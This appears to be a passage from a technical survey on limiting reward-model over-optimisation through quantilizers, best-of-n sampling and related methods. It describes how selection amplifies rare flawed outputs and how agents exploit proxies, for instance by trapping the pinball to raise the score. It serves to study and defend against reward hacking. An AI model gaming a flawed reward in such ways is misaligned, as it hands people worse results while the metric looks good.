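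One reply to the post considers training data in which every example already has a reward. Engineers could then directly request from the generator outputs with rewards in the top 5% of those seen so far. Another reply argues that unsafe training data are a more important problem than the statistical drawback of selection. This seems right, since a generator that fits its data well also reproduces any harmful content in them.

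### The generator's own defects

Real generators reproduce their training distribution imperfectly, and the training method affects which errors are likely. A GAN's discriminator penalises unrealistic pictures but does little to penalise the absence of a kind of picture. If a GAN produces convincing dogs and no cats, there are no bad cats for the discriminator to penalise. This failure is called mode dropping, and selecting among the GAN's samples can't restore the missing pictures.

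Training on likelihood strongly penalizes a model for missing kinds of real examples, because log γ(x) falls without limit as the probability of a real example x approaches zero. It penalizes garbage much less. If 1% of a model's samples were garbage, the probability of each real photograph would fall by at most 1%, which would lower its log-likelihood by about 0.0145 bits. Glow's negative log-likelihood for an average CIFAR-10 photograph is around 10,600 bits, so removing the garbage would barely improve the training score.

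Text models have a related problem because they choose many words in a row. If each word has a one-in-10,000 chance of being badly wrong, about 9.5% of 1,000-word texts will contain at least one such word.

Metrics computed over a whole collection of samples are little help in detecting rare garbage. The best dedicated generator in Yin and colleagues' comparison had a far better FID than BigGAN, but researchers usually compute FID from about 50,000 samples, which would probably include none of the one-in-a-million artefacts from the invented example.

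Some flaws affect many samples. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) argues that diffusion models often give images an "airbrushed" look because they reproduce fine detail poorly, though it doesn't count how many images have this look. If every candidate has the same flaw, the selection rule cannot remove it.

The agenda's objection that a system may be much better at telling objects apart than at making them applies to such flaws. A small difference, such as a slightly wrong shade of paint, matters less for the rating method than for a discriminator, since people may not care about it. But such differences mean that a rating model trained only on real photographs is always scoring pictures slightly unlike its training data. Engineers can reduce this problem by asking people to rate the generator's samples.

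Taylor and colleagues also consider requiring the new objects to match real ones only in their important features, which a second network would learn to extract. They warn that this network could have its own adversarial examples, meaning strange objects whose extracted features match those of real screwdrivers. If the discriminator can judge grammar but is too weak to judge content, the generator learns only to write grammatical answers, which may be wrong.

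## Choosing at random from the top-rated fraction

A generator that produces one bad picture in a million is good enough for most uses if nobody selects among its samples. Selection makes some outputs more common than they were under γ, possibly including the bad ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on how systems exploit flawed scores, calls it "amplification" when a rare error of the base model becomes common. A quantilizer limits amplification to a factor of 1/q, where the engineer chooses q.

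### The rule and its guarantee

Let t be the predicted rating that separates the top fraction q of the base distribution from the rest. A quantilizer returns the output x with probability

π(x) = γ(x)/q if r̂(x) > t, and π(x) = 0 if r̂(x) < t.

Outputs that score exactly t share the remaining probability in proportion to γ. Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1 and keeps the generator's proportions within the top fraction. If the generator makes one of these pictures twice as often as another, the quantilizer also picks it twice as often, even if it has a lower predicted rating.

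*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a generator with three possible outputs, which have probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A maximiser therefore always returns the 2% output, which is the worst of the three. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the top-rated 10% of the probability mass, made up of 2% from the worst output and 8% from the best. It returns the worst output one time in five, and its average acceptability is 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the generator alone. The average rises to 0.88 with q = 0.51, but with q = 0.02 the quantilizer always returns the worst output, as the maximiser does.

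The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Since π(x) is at most γ(x)/q for every x,

E_π[c] = Σ π(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (γ(x)/q)c(x) = E_γ[c]/q,

where E_π and E_γ are averages over the quantilizer's outputs and the generator's. With q = 0.1 the expected cost is at most ten times what it would be under γ, and with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. The proof makes no assumption about the rating model, and c can measure a harm that nobody has thought of.

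Let the cost c be 1 for an artefact and 0 for anything else, so that the expected cost is the probability of getting an artefact. In the invented example, one sample in a million is an artefact, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns an artefact with probability at most one in ten thousand. The probability reaches this bound because every artefact scores 20 and falls in the top 1%. An exhaustive search for the highest r̂ always returns an artefact.

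The table shows what happens as q falls, assuming that people would rate an artefact −10 and that the rating model is right on average about ordinary photographs.

| q | Chance of an artefact | Average predicted rating | Average true rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.38 | 3.35 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 4.12 | 3.82 |
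| 0.00001 | 1 in 10 | 6.05 | 3.05 |
| 0.000001 | Certain | 20.00 | −10.00 |

As q decreases, the true rating peaks at about 3.85, when q is near 0.00006, and then falls sharply. The predicted rating keeps rising steadily, so an engineer who watched only that rating would miss the drop.

The guarantee also gives a lower limit on the true rating. Let k be the average amount by which the rating model overrates the generator's samples, counting underrated samples as zero. Then

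E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − k/q.

In the example k is 0.00003, so with q = 0.01 the true rating is at most 0.003 below the predicted one.

### The worst case behind the rule

Taylor proved that no other rule respecting the same limit on cost chooses better-rated outputs. Suppose a rule π satisfies E_π[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q for every non-negative cost c. Take any output x* and a cost equal to 1/γ(x*) on x* and zero elsewhere. This cost averages 1 under γ and π(x*)/γ(x*) under π, so π(x*) can be at most γ(x*)/q.

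The limit on cost therefore caps the probability of each output separately. The quantilizer is the distribution with the highest average predicted rating under these caps. We construct it by giving the top-rated output as much probability as its cap allows, then doing the same for the next one, until the probabilities add up to 1.

This argument treats the cost as if an adversary chose it after seeing the rule, limited only by its average under γ. The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole cost on the output with the largest density ratio. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* calls the optimality theorem the important part of Taylor's work, because other methods also keep a system close to a safe starting point. The theorem covers the case where someone knows nothing about the true cost except that the base distribution is safe on average.

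The adversary is also the reason the quantilizer chooses at random. A rule that always returns the same image x has a density ratio of 1/γ(x), which is about 10³²⁰⁰ for a typical small photograph under the Glow model described earlier. An adversary could make that one image enormously harmful while barely changing the average harm under γ. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the same problem affects any rule that returns the single output with the best weighted sum of predicted rating and similarity to γ.

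Other worst-case assumptions lead to other rules. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of penalties with a parameter α. As α approaches 1, the penalty becomes the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio. As α grows without limit, the penalty approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which is the quantity a quantilizer controls. For a quantilizer, these two values are equal because its density ratio is 1/q for every output above the threshold. With q = 0.01, both are log 100, or about 4.6.

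*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains against a worst case and shows that its objective is equivalent to a form of regularisation (a penalty or limit that restrains optimisation).

### Drawing from a finite batch

In practice, the system picks at random from the qN highest-rated of N samples, as described earlier. Another comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests using a language model, or a model trained to imitate people, to generate the samples.

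The bound on expected cost holds exactly for any batch size. The expected cost of the pick is the expected average cost of the qN samples kept. Their total cost can't exceed the total for all N samples, which averages N·E_γ[c], so dividing by qN gives the same bound, E_γ[c]/q.

A finite batch loses some predicted rating because the estimated threshold is slightly off. The error in a quantile estimated from N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, a standard result that appears in *An Empirical Quantile Estimation Approach to Nonlinear Optimization Problems with Chance Constraints* (2022). The share of γ above the estimated threshold has a standard deviation of about √(q(1−q)/N).

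With N = 10,000 and q = 0.01, that is 0.1 percentage points, so between 0.9% and 1.1% of γ usually lies above the threshold. In the invented example, this lowers the average predicted rating by about 0.002. With N = 100, the system keeps a single sample, so the rule becomes best-of-n, and the average is about 0.16 lower.

### When the guarantee is worth having

A quantilizer is useful if E_γ[c]/q is acceptably small and the top fraction contains enough good outputs. Stuart Armstrong examined this by plotting the proxy (r̂ for photographs) against the cost, the amount by which the true objective falls short of the proxy.

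Quantilization can work when most outputs with fairly high proxy scores have a low cost and the high-cost outputs are a small fraction with the very highest scores. Even then, q can be so large that it lets in too many mediocre outputs, or so small that only the high-cost outputs remain. The top and bottom rows of the table above show these two problems.

Sometimes an output can only score high on the proxy by being bad in other ways. Suppose a rating model has learned little except that people like bright colours. The top 1% of the generator's pictures will then be garish, and picking one of them at random doesn't help. Armstrong attributes this problem to a terrible choice of proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, saying that weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward signal.

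Armstrong also considered choosing among all actions whose proxy score is within some percentage of the maximum. This is less likely to return a mediocre action but more likely to return a harmful one. In the invented example, the maximum score is 20, so everything within 10% of it is an artefact.

He thought the variant would work best when the score has a known cap that a safe plan can reach, such as a cap of one paper clip when the machine already has steel and tools. If we cap predicted ratings at 3 and choose at random among the generator's samples that reach the cap, we get a quantilizer with q of about 1/740, which returns an artefact about once in 1,350 tries.

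Everitt and colleagues describe a related condition in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their setting, choosing at random works when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, which show the agent a false reward. The agent can move to any state and stay there, and it picks at random among the states whose observed reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, meets a threshold. For 100 corrupt states out of 10,000, their formula sets the threshold at 1 − √(100/10,000) = 0.9. If 1,000 states pass, at most 100 of them are corrupt, so the agent has at least a 90% chance of a true reward of 0.9 or more.

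All of these guarantees depend on a limit on the cost under γ, and we may not know a useful one. An engineer could estimate the rate of artefacts by examining samples. If 10,000 samples contain none, the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. With q = 0.01, that only limits the chance of returning an artefact to 3%. To lower this limit to 1 in 10,000, the engineer would need about three million samples without an artefact.

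The objection is stronger for an agent that acts in the open world, because a disaster too rare to appear in any sample could account for most of the average harm. Photographs are an easier case because a rating model whose predictions stay on a scale from 1 to 10 can't overrate any picture by more than 9 points.

Prompting a language model also counts as selection. In a short forum post, Carey describes a prompted language model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would have written the prompt. If that probability is one in 10²⁰, the guarantee limits expected harm only to 10²⁰ times that of the model's ordinary text, which is almost useless in practice.

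### When imitation or full optimisation does better

Taylor's result assumes that costs are never negative, so hidden factors can only make an output's true rating lower than its score. Carey drops this assumption and writes the true rating as r = r̂ + I, where I is the "implicit reward", everything the score leaves out. His only general requirement is that I averages at least −k under γ. In his setting γ comes from human demonstrations, and the requirement reflects the idea that a good teacher will demonstrate whatever the instructions leave out.

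The best rule then depends on how far I can go in each direction. In the table, b is a fixed limit.

| Possible errors of r̂ | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true rating |
|---|---|---|
| Overrates by any amount, underrates by at most b | Quantilizer | E_π[r̂] − k/q − b(1−q)/q |
| Overrates by at most b, underrates by any amount | Maximiser or plain imitation, whichever guarantees more | max r̂ − b, or E_γ[r̂] − k |
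| No limit in either direction | Plain imitation | E_γ[r̂] − k |

If overrating is at most b, a maximiser loses at most b, and imitation loses at most k on average. Carey shows that the guarantee for any rule between these two is at best a weighted average of their guarantees, so it can't be better than the stronger of the two.

If the errors have no limits, underrated outputs can cancel out overrated ones in the average. Suppose people would rate the top 1% of pictures 99 points below their predicted ratings, and all the others one point above. The errors average zero under γ, so imitation loses nothing. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns only pictures from the top 1%, so it loses 99 points. Multiplying all the errors by a thousand also multiplies this loss by a thousand, but the average error stays at zero.

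This kind of hiding is a serious problem for agents. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For photographs, an engineer can avoid this problem by measuring overrating separately, as in the definition of k earlier in this section, so that underrated pictures can't cancel it out.

Even where quantilization has the best guarantee, the best value of q may be 1. If predicted ratings hardly vary between samples, selection adds risk and gains very little.

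### Three simulated tasks

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy score that differed from the true one:

- **Mountain Car:** A car between two hills has to reach a finishing line, and the true score falls by one for every time step it takes. The proxy is how far to the right the car is.
- **Hopper:** A simulated one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward. The proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle.
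- **Video Pinball:** The proxy is the score in the game, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true score subtracts a penalty for the time the ball spends there.

Carey took the base distribution from recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 runs), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380). He ranked the runs by proxy score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate those runs. He compared these quantilizers with a network trained to imitate all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise the proxy. The charts show results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, though the methods description gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5.

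On all three tasks, the agent that maximised the proxy got a high proxy score but a low true score, and the quantilizers did better. On Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation, but larger values of q made little difference. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong.

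Quantilization did best on Hopper, even though the theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, where the bumper penalty can only lower the true score. Carey had expected it to do well on Hopper because the human runs with the most forward lean also tended to have higher true scores.

Small samples may explain some of the disappointing results. The top 1% is only about 38 runs of Hopper, nine of Mountain Car and four of Video Pinball. A system that ranks a generator's samples avoids this problem because it can draw more samples and doesn't need to train a new network for each q. The experiments are good evidence that imitating selected examples is safer than maximising a bad proxy, but much weaker evidence about how well selection works with a strong generator.

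### Setting q

*MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method that resists the exploitation of rewards, notes that the right strength of regularisation is hard to judge, especially when overseers can't detect exploitation as it happens. For a quantilizer, the limit on the true rating gives one way to choose. If an engineer knows the average overrating k, the best guarantee comes from the q that maximises

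E_π[r̂] − k/q.

Lowering q raises both the average predicted rating and the amount deducted from it. At the best q, the guaranteed true rating equals the threshold t, because including the next candidates raises the guarantee as long as their predicted ratings are above it.

Suppose predicted ratings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the average error k is 0.01, the quantilizer should keep the top 2.6%, which guarantees an average true rating of at least 1.94. If k is 0.1, it should keep the top 18%, and the guarantee falls to 0.90. If k is 0.4 or more, no value of q guarantees an average true rating above 0, the average predicted rating. In Taylor's 2016 version, the system does nothing if it can't guarantee a positive result. A rating model of human taste could easily have an average error of this size, so the guarantee may justify far less selection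 than works well in practice.

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) starts from a different measure of reliability. His model gives each option a probability distribution over possible values instead of a single number. Gillen writes about an agent's policies, but the method also fits photographs and their ratings. It works as follows:

1. For each picture, define the loss as minus the logarithm of the density that the model gave to the true rating. The loss is low when the model gave a high density to the right answer.
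2. Find a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on the average loss for new samples from γ. The engineer can estimate it from rated pictures kept out of training.
3. Add a constant so that the loss is never negative. It then counts as a cost, and its average after selection is at most 1/q times its average under γ.
4. For each possible rule for choosing, find the lowest average true rating consistent with this limit. Use the rule for which this lowest rating is highest.

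The resulting rule is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also leaves out the very top of the ranking, because the loss penalizes errors less where the model is uncertain. If the model predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation s, an error of e adds e²/(2s²) to the loss, so an error ten times as large adds the same amount where s is ten times as large.

When uncertainty rises steeply with rating, the top-rated pictures can have lower worst plausible ratings than more ordinary pictures. In a reply to a comment, Gillen compares the rule to a quantilizer that ranks by a lower limit on the true value instead of by the estimate. Under Taylor's limit on the average size of the errors, an error of a given size counts the same wherever it occurs, so the best rule is always a quantilizer that keeps the top-rated outputs.

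In the invented example, cutting off the top would remove the artefacts if the model were very uncertain about them, but not if it were confidently wrong.

The method also needs a good bound, and bounds derived from theory alone can be very loose. Gillen cites one that caps a digit classifier's error at about 16%, when its estimated error was 1.8%. A loose bound means a larger q and weaker selection. One commenter warned that, in practice, people will always be tempted to gain a little more by letting the system optimise slightly harder. Gillen agreed, though he hoped that a calculated q would be less tempting to change than an arbitrary one.

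Another commenter pointed out that almost every regularisation method, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. Proving that a rule is optimal therefore isn't enough to recommend it. We also need to know whether its worst case resembles the errors that real rating models make, which is harder to establish.

Gillen then led a team that studied the subject at AI Safety Camp, a programme of short research projects. The team concluded in June 2023 that an agent with ideal beliefs about the errors doesn't need a quantilizer. It can work out the average true rating for each candidate's predicted rating, and choose the candidate with the highest average. In the invented example, such an agent would expect a picture with a predicted rating of 20 to have a true rating of −10, and would choose a different one.

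In one of the team's examples, the errors were normally distributed, with a standard deviation that varied at random from action to action. A very high proxy value then mostly indicated a large error, and the best actions had proxy values fairly close to zero. In another example, the true values and the errors had equal standard deviations. The expected true value kept rising with the proxy value unless the errors had a tail that was both heavier than that of the true values and at least as heavy as an exponential distribution's.

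But nobody has ideal beliefs. An agent has to estimate how the errors behave, and maximising with a flawed estimate tends to select the options it rates too highly. When the team simulated an agent with approximate beliefs, the problem returned. They therefore considered randomised rules such as quantilizers to cope with mistaken beliefs, but had not finished testing whether these do better than maximising the estimate.

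## Taking the best of n samples

Engineers who choose among a generator's samples with a rating model usually use best-of-n rather than a quantilizer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of methods for training language models on people's preferences, describes best-of-n as a simple method that needs no extra training and works with almost any model. It also warns that if the rating model is flawed, picking the top-scoring response can make the problem worse. How much worse depends on n, which plays the role that 1/q plays for a quantilizer.

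### The distribution of the winner

Let F(x) be the share of the base distribution with a lower predicted rating than x. Assume for now that ties and repeated samples are too rare to matter. The picture x wins if one of the n draws gives x and the other n − 1 all score lower. A particular draw gives x with probability γ(x), the others all score lower with probability F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could be the one that gives x. Best-of-n therefore returns x with probability

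π(x) = n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · γ(x).

The density ratio is n·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, which can't exceed n because F(x) is at most 1. With n = 100, the top-rated picture becomes 100 times as likely as under γ, a picture rated above 99% of the distribution becomes 37 times as likely, and the median picture is almost never selected.

As with a quantilizer, this cap on the density ratio limits the expected cost, here to n times its value under γ. The limit holds even with ties, and for any way of ranking the samples, because the selected sample's cost can't exceed the total cost of the batch.

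A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit on cost, but it returns only outputs from the top 1/n of the distribution. Best-of-100 returns a picture from outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, because the chance that all 100 samples fall outside it is 0.99¹⁰⁰. This is why its average predicted rating in the invented example is slightly lower than the quantilizer's (2.51 against 2.67).

The comparison comes out differently if we measure the distance from γ by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the selected outputs. The winner's F is the largest of n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that largest number averages −1/n. So

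KL = log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The quantilizer with q = 1/n has a KL divergence from γ of log(1/q) = log n, which is almost 1 higher than that of best-of-n when n is large. With n = 100, the divergence is 4.61 for the quantilizer and 3.62 for best-of-n. To bring its divergence down to 3.62, a quantilizer would have to keep the top 2.7%, and its average predicted rating would then be 2.31, lower than that of best-of-n. Best-of-n is therefore more efficient if the average drift from γ matters, and the quantilizer is if the worst case matters.

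*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Suppose the generator is a fair coin and the rating model prefers heads. Selection can at most produce a coin that always lands heads, whose KL divergence from the fair coin is log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1, as it is for photographs. Short answers may not meet this condition.

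Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner has a higher predicted rating than a fresh sample from γ at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 91% for n = 10 and 99.9% for n = 1,000.

### The one-in-a-million artefact

In the invented example, an artefact outscores every ordinary picture, so best-of-n returns an artefact whenever the batch contains one. The chance that a batch contains an artefact is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

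| n | Chance of an artefact | Average predicted rating | Average true rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 14.4 | −4.5 |

The true rating peaks when n is around 17,000. When n is one million, 37% of batches contain no artefact, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.000001 always returns an artefact.

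If the rating model also overrated some realistic pictures, the true rating could start to fall at a much smaller n.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Finding the peak for a real rating model would take a very large number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by having a large rating model play the part of the human raters. Their experiment worked as follows:

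1. A language model that had already learned from human demonstrations wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions.
2. A "gold" rating model with 6 billion parameters scored both responses, and the one with the higher score always counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10% for testing.
3. They trained smaller rating models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these preferences.
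4. They optimised the language model's responses against one of the smaller models, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and R for the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

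where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and rating model. Roughly speaking, α measures how much optimisation helps at first and β how quickly the benefit wears off.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the gold score is highest at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the gain falls back to zero at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

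These distances correspond to very different batch sizes, because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. For example, if the peak came at a KL divergence of 4, n would be about 150 there, and the gain would vanish at a KL divergence of 16, where n is about 24 million.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. They also found that:

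- Larger rating models had a smaller β, and the value changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so larger rating models allowed more optimisation before the peak.
- Rating models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. More data helped after that, but the researchers found no neat formula for how much, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes.
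- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. When the researchers compared the methods at equal predicted ratings they looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

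The last result means that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two different methods are optimising.

Random noise in the ratings can't explain the fall. If true ratings and errors are independent and normally distributed, with averages of zero, the expected true rating of an output with predicted rating r̂ is

r̂ · Var(r)/(Var(r) + Var(e)).

With equal variances, each extra point of predicted rating still adds half a point of true rating. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the rating model's training data.

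The gold model also makes mistakes. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning response was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is leaving out the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They also warn that errors shared between the rating models might make the results differ from those with human raters.

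The exact formulas are less certain than the rise and fall of the true score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate rating model, and used GPT-4's judgments as the true score. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but the best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted them about equally well.

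### Coverage and the limits of best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how good any method of choosing among samples can be when the rating model has a certain error. They measure the error by ε, the root mean square of r̂ − r over the base distribution. They define the coverage C of a target distribution as its average density ratio relative to γ. If 5% of a generator's answers are correct, and the target is to sample only from the correct ones, C = 20. A lower C means the generator produces good outputs more often.

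Up to constant factors, best-of-n falls short of the target's true rating by at most

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε√n,

where R is the top of the rating scale and n is large enough compared with C. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good output. The second term grows because selection favours overrated outputs. It follows from the cap on the density ratio: by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error after selection is at most ε times the square root of the average density ratio, which is at most n.

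Balancing the two terms gives a shortfall that scales as ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n does better in general. The best possible method has a shortfall that scales as ε. If ε = 0.001 and we ignore the constants, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible method.

However, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the optimum if the target makes no output more than a modest number of times likelier than γ does. The example with 5% correct answers meets this condition, since the target makes each correct answer exactly 20 times as likely.

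Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the quantilizer's step with a ramp. An output's density ratio is zero if its predicted rating is below a threshold λ, and (r̂ − λ)/β if it is above. (This β is a setting that the engineer chooses, unrelated to the one in the curves above.) The method has three steps:

1. Draw N samples and find the λ for which the density ratios average 1 over the batch.
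2. Go through a batch of samples in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its density ratio.
3. Return the first sample accepted, or one extra sample if the batch runs out.

The density ratio is at most about R/β however many samples the system draws, so a larger N makes the method follow the ramp more accurately without making the selection stronger. With the right β, the method matches the best possible shortfall up to a constant factor. Choosing that β requires C and ε, which engineers usually don't know.

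The ramp protects less well than a quantilizer against the invented artefacts, because it uses the size of the predicted rating, not just the ranking. With λ = 2, the average predicted rating is about 2.7, nearly the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But an artefact's predicted rating exceeds the threshold by 18 points, which gives it a very high density ratio, so the ramp returns an artefact about 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the quantilizer. A rating scale with a lower maximum would reduce this difference.

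Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, harder mathematics and science questions. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single sample for one language model, Phi-3-Mini. OASST was the smallest of the four rating models and ARMO-RM the largest.

| Questions and rating model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
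| GSM8K, ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MATH (harder problems), OASST | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| MATH, ARMO-RM | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The new method prevented the loss of accuracy with the weakest rating model on GSM8K, but many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because the researchers used the best β they found but a fixed, very large n. They suspect that the differences are small because answers are marked only as right or wrong, in which case best-of-n should be nearly optimal.

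### Choosing n

An engineer who keeps using best-of-n needs to know when to stop adding samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that, as n increases, the average true rating either keeps rising, keeps falling, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true rating, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose people rate a picture 1 if its predicted rating is in the top 10% but not the top 0.1%, or if it is in the top millionth, and 0 otherwise. The average true rating of best-of-n is then 0.10 at n = 1, 0.95 at n = 50, 0.01 at n = 10,000 and nearly 1 at n = 10 million, so it changes direction twice. The result holds if the true rating itself changes direction at most once as the predicted rating increases, as it does in the invented example.

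When there is a single peak, finding it is straightforward. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune, which needs a set of outputs with both predicted and true ratings. It replaces each predicted rating with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1, and solves

∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The left side is the rate at which the average true rating changes with n, so the solution is the n at which further sampling stops helping.

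They apply the same idea to two variants. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n samples at random, with probability proportional to exp(λr̂). Here λ sets how strongly the choice favours high ratings. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and takes the best of that many samples. Its density ratio is at most μ + 1, the average number of samples. If predicted ratings are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average predicted rating.

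In one experiment they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and deliberately made a rating model wrong about the 5% it rated highest. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ had an average true rating about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small rating models on a larger one's preferences, as Gao and colleagues did, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Where over-optimisation occurred, tuning n or λ kept the true rating at its peak.

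HedgeTune can only account for errors that appear in its calibration data. In the invented example, the data would probably include no artefacts, so the algorithm would find no peak and recommend the largest n allowed.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) tries to estimate the risk of over-optimisation using only predicted ratings. It treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, over-optimisation can occur when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely. Suppose half of all answers are correct, with an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Correct and incorrect answers are equally common above a score of 2, but above 4 there are 17 incorrect answers for every correct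 one. The paper's rule for when to stop sampling depends on the scores separating correct from incorrect answers, and the researchers say other cases need more work.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) instead proposes using an independent check of true quality before deployment to test how well the rating model is calibrated among its highest scores. This avoids relying on the rating model itself to detect its errors, but somebody still has to find and judge enough of the rare top-scoring outputs.

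### Penalising unusual samples

Another approach is to correct the ranking by lowering each response's predicted rating according to how unusual the response is for the rating model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it restrains selection without considering which unusual responses the rating model is likely to misrate.

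Their method uses the rating model's internal features, the numbers that its early layers compute from a response. A second network learns to predict these features on ordinary samples from the generator. It tends to predict them poorly for responses unlike those samples, so its squared prediction error serves as the penalty. The system picks the response with the highest value of r̂ minus a multiple of the penalty. Since the penalty only changes how the responses are ranked, the limit on expected cost still holds.

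They trained the second network on responses to GSM8K questions and tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter language model and the OASST rating model. The table shows accuracy with n = 512.

| Ranking | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Predicted rating with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

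Ranking by predicted rating alone had reached 79.3%, 11.5% and 17.3% at smaller values of n, so the penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K and part of it on the other two. But picking the least unusual response, without using the rating model, did almost as well as ranking with the penalty on GSM8K and better on the other two, so most of the benefit in these tests came from avoiding unusual responses. We would need tests with a stronger rating model to know how much the penalty helps when the predicted ratings are worth using.

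## Fine-tuning the generator with a penalty for drifting from it

Best-of-n with n = 512 runs the generator 512 times for each answer. Developers of language models often move this work into training. They copy the generator, sample responses from the copy, score them with the rating model, and adjust the copy to make high-scoring responses more likely. After training, one sample per answer is enough. This training is the last stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and some developers fine-tune image generators in a similar way.

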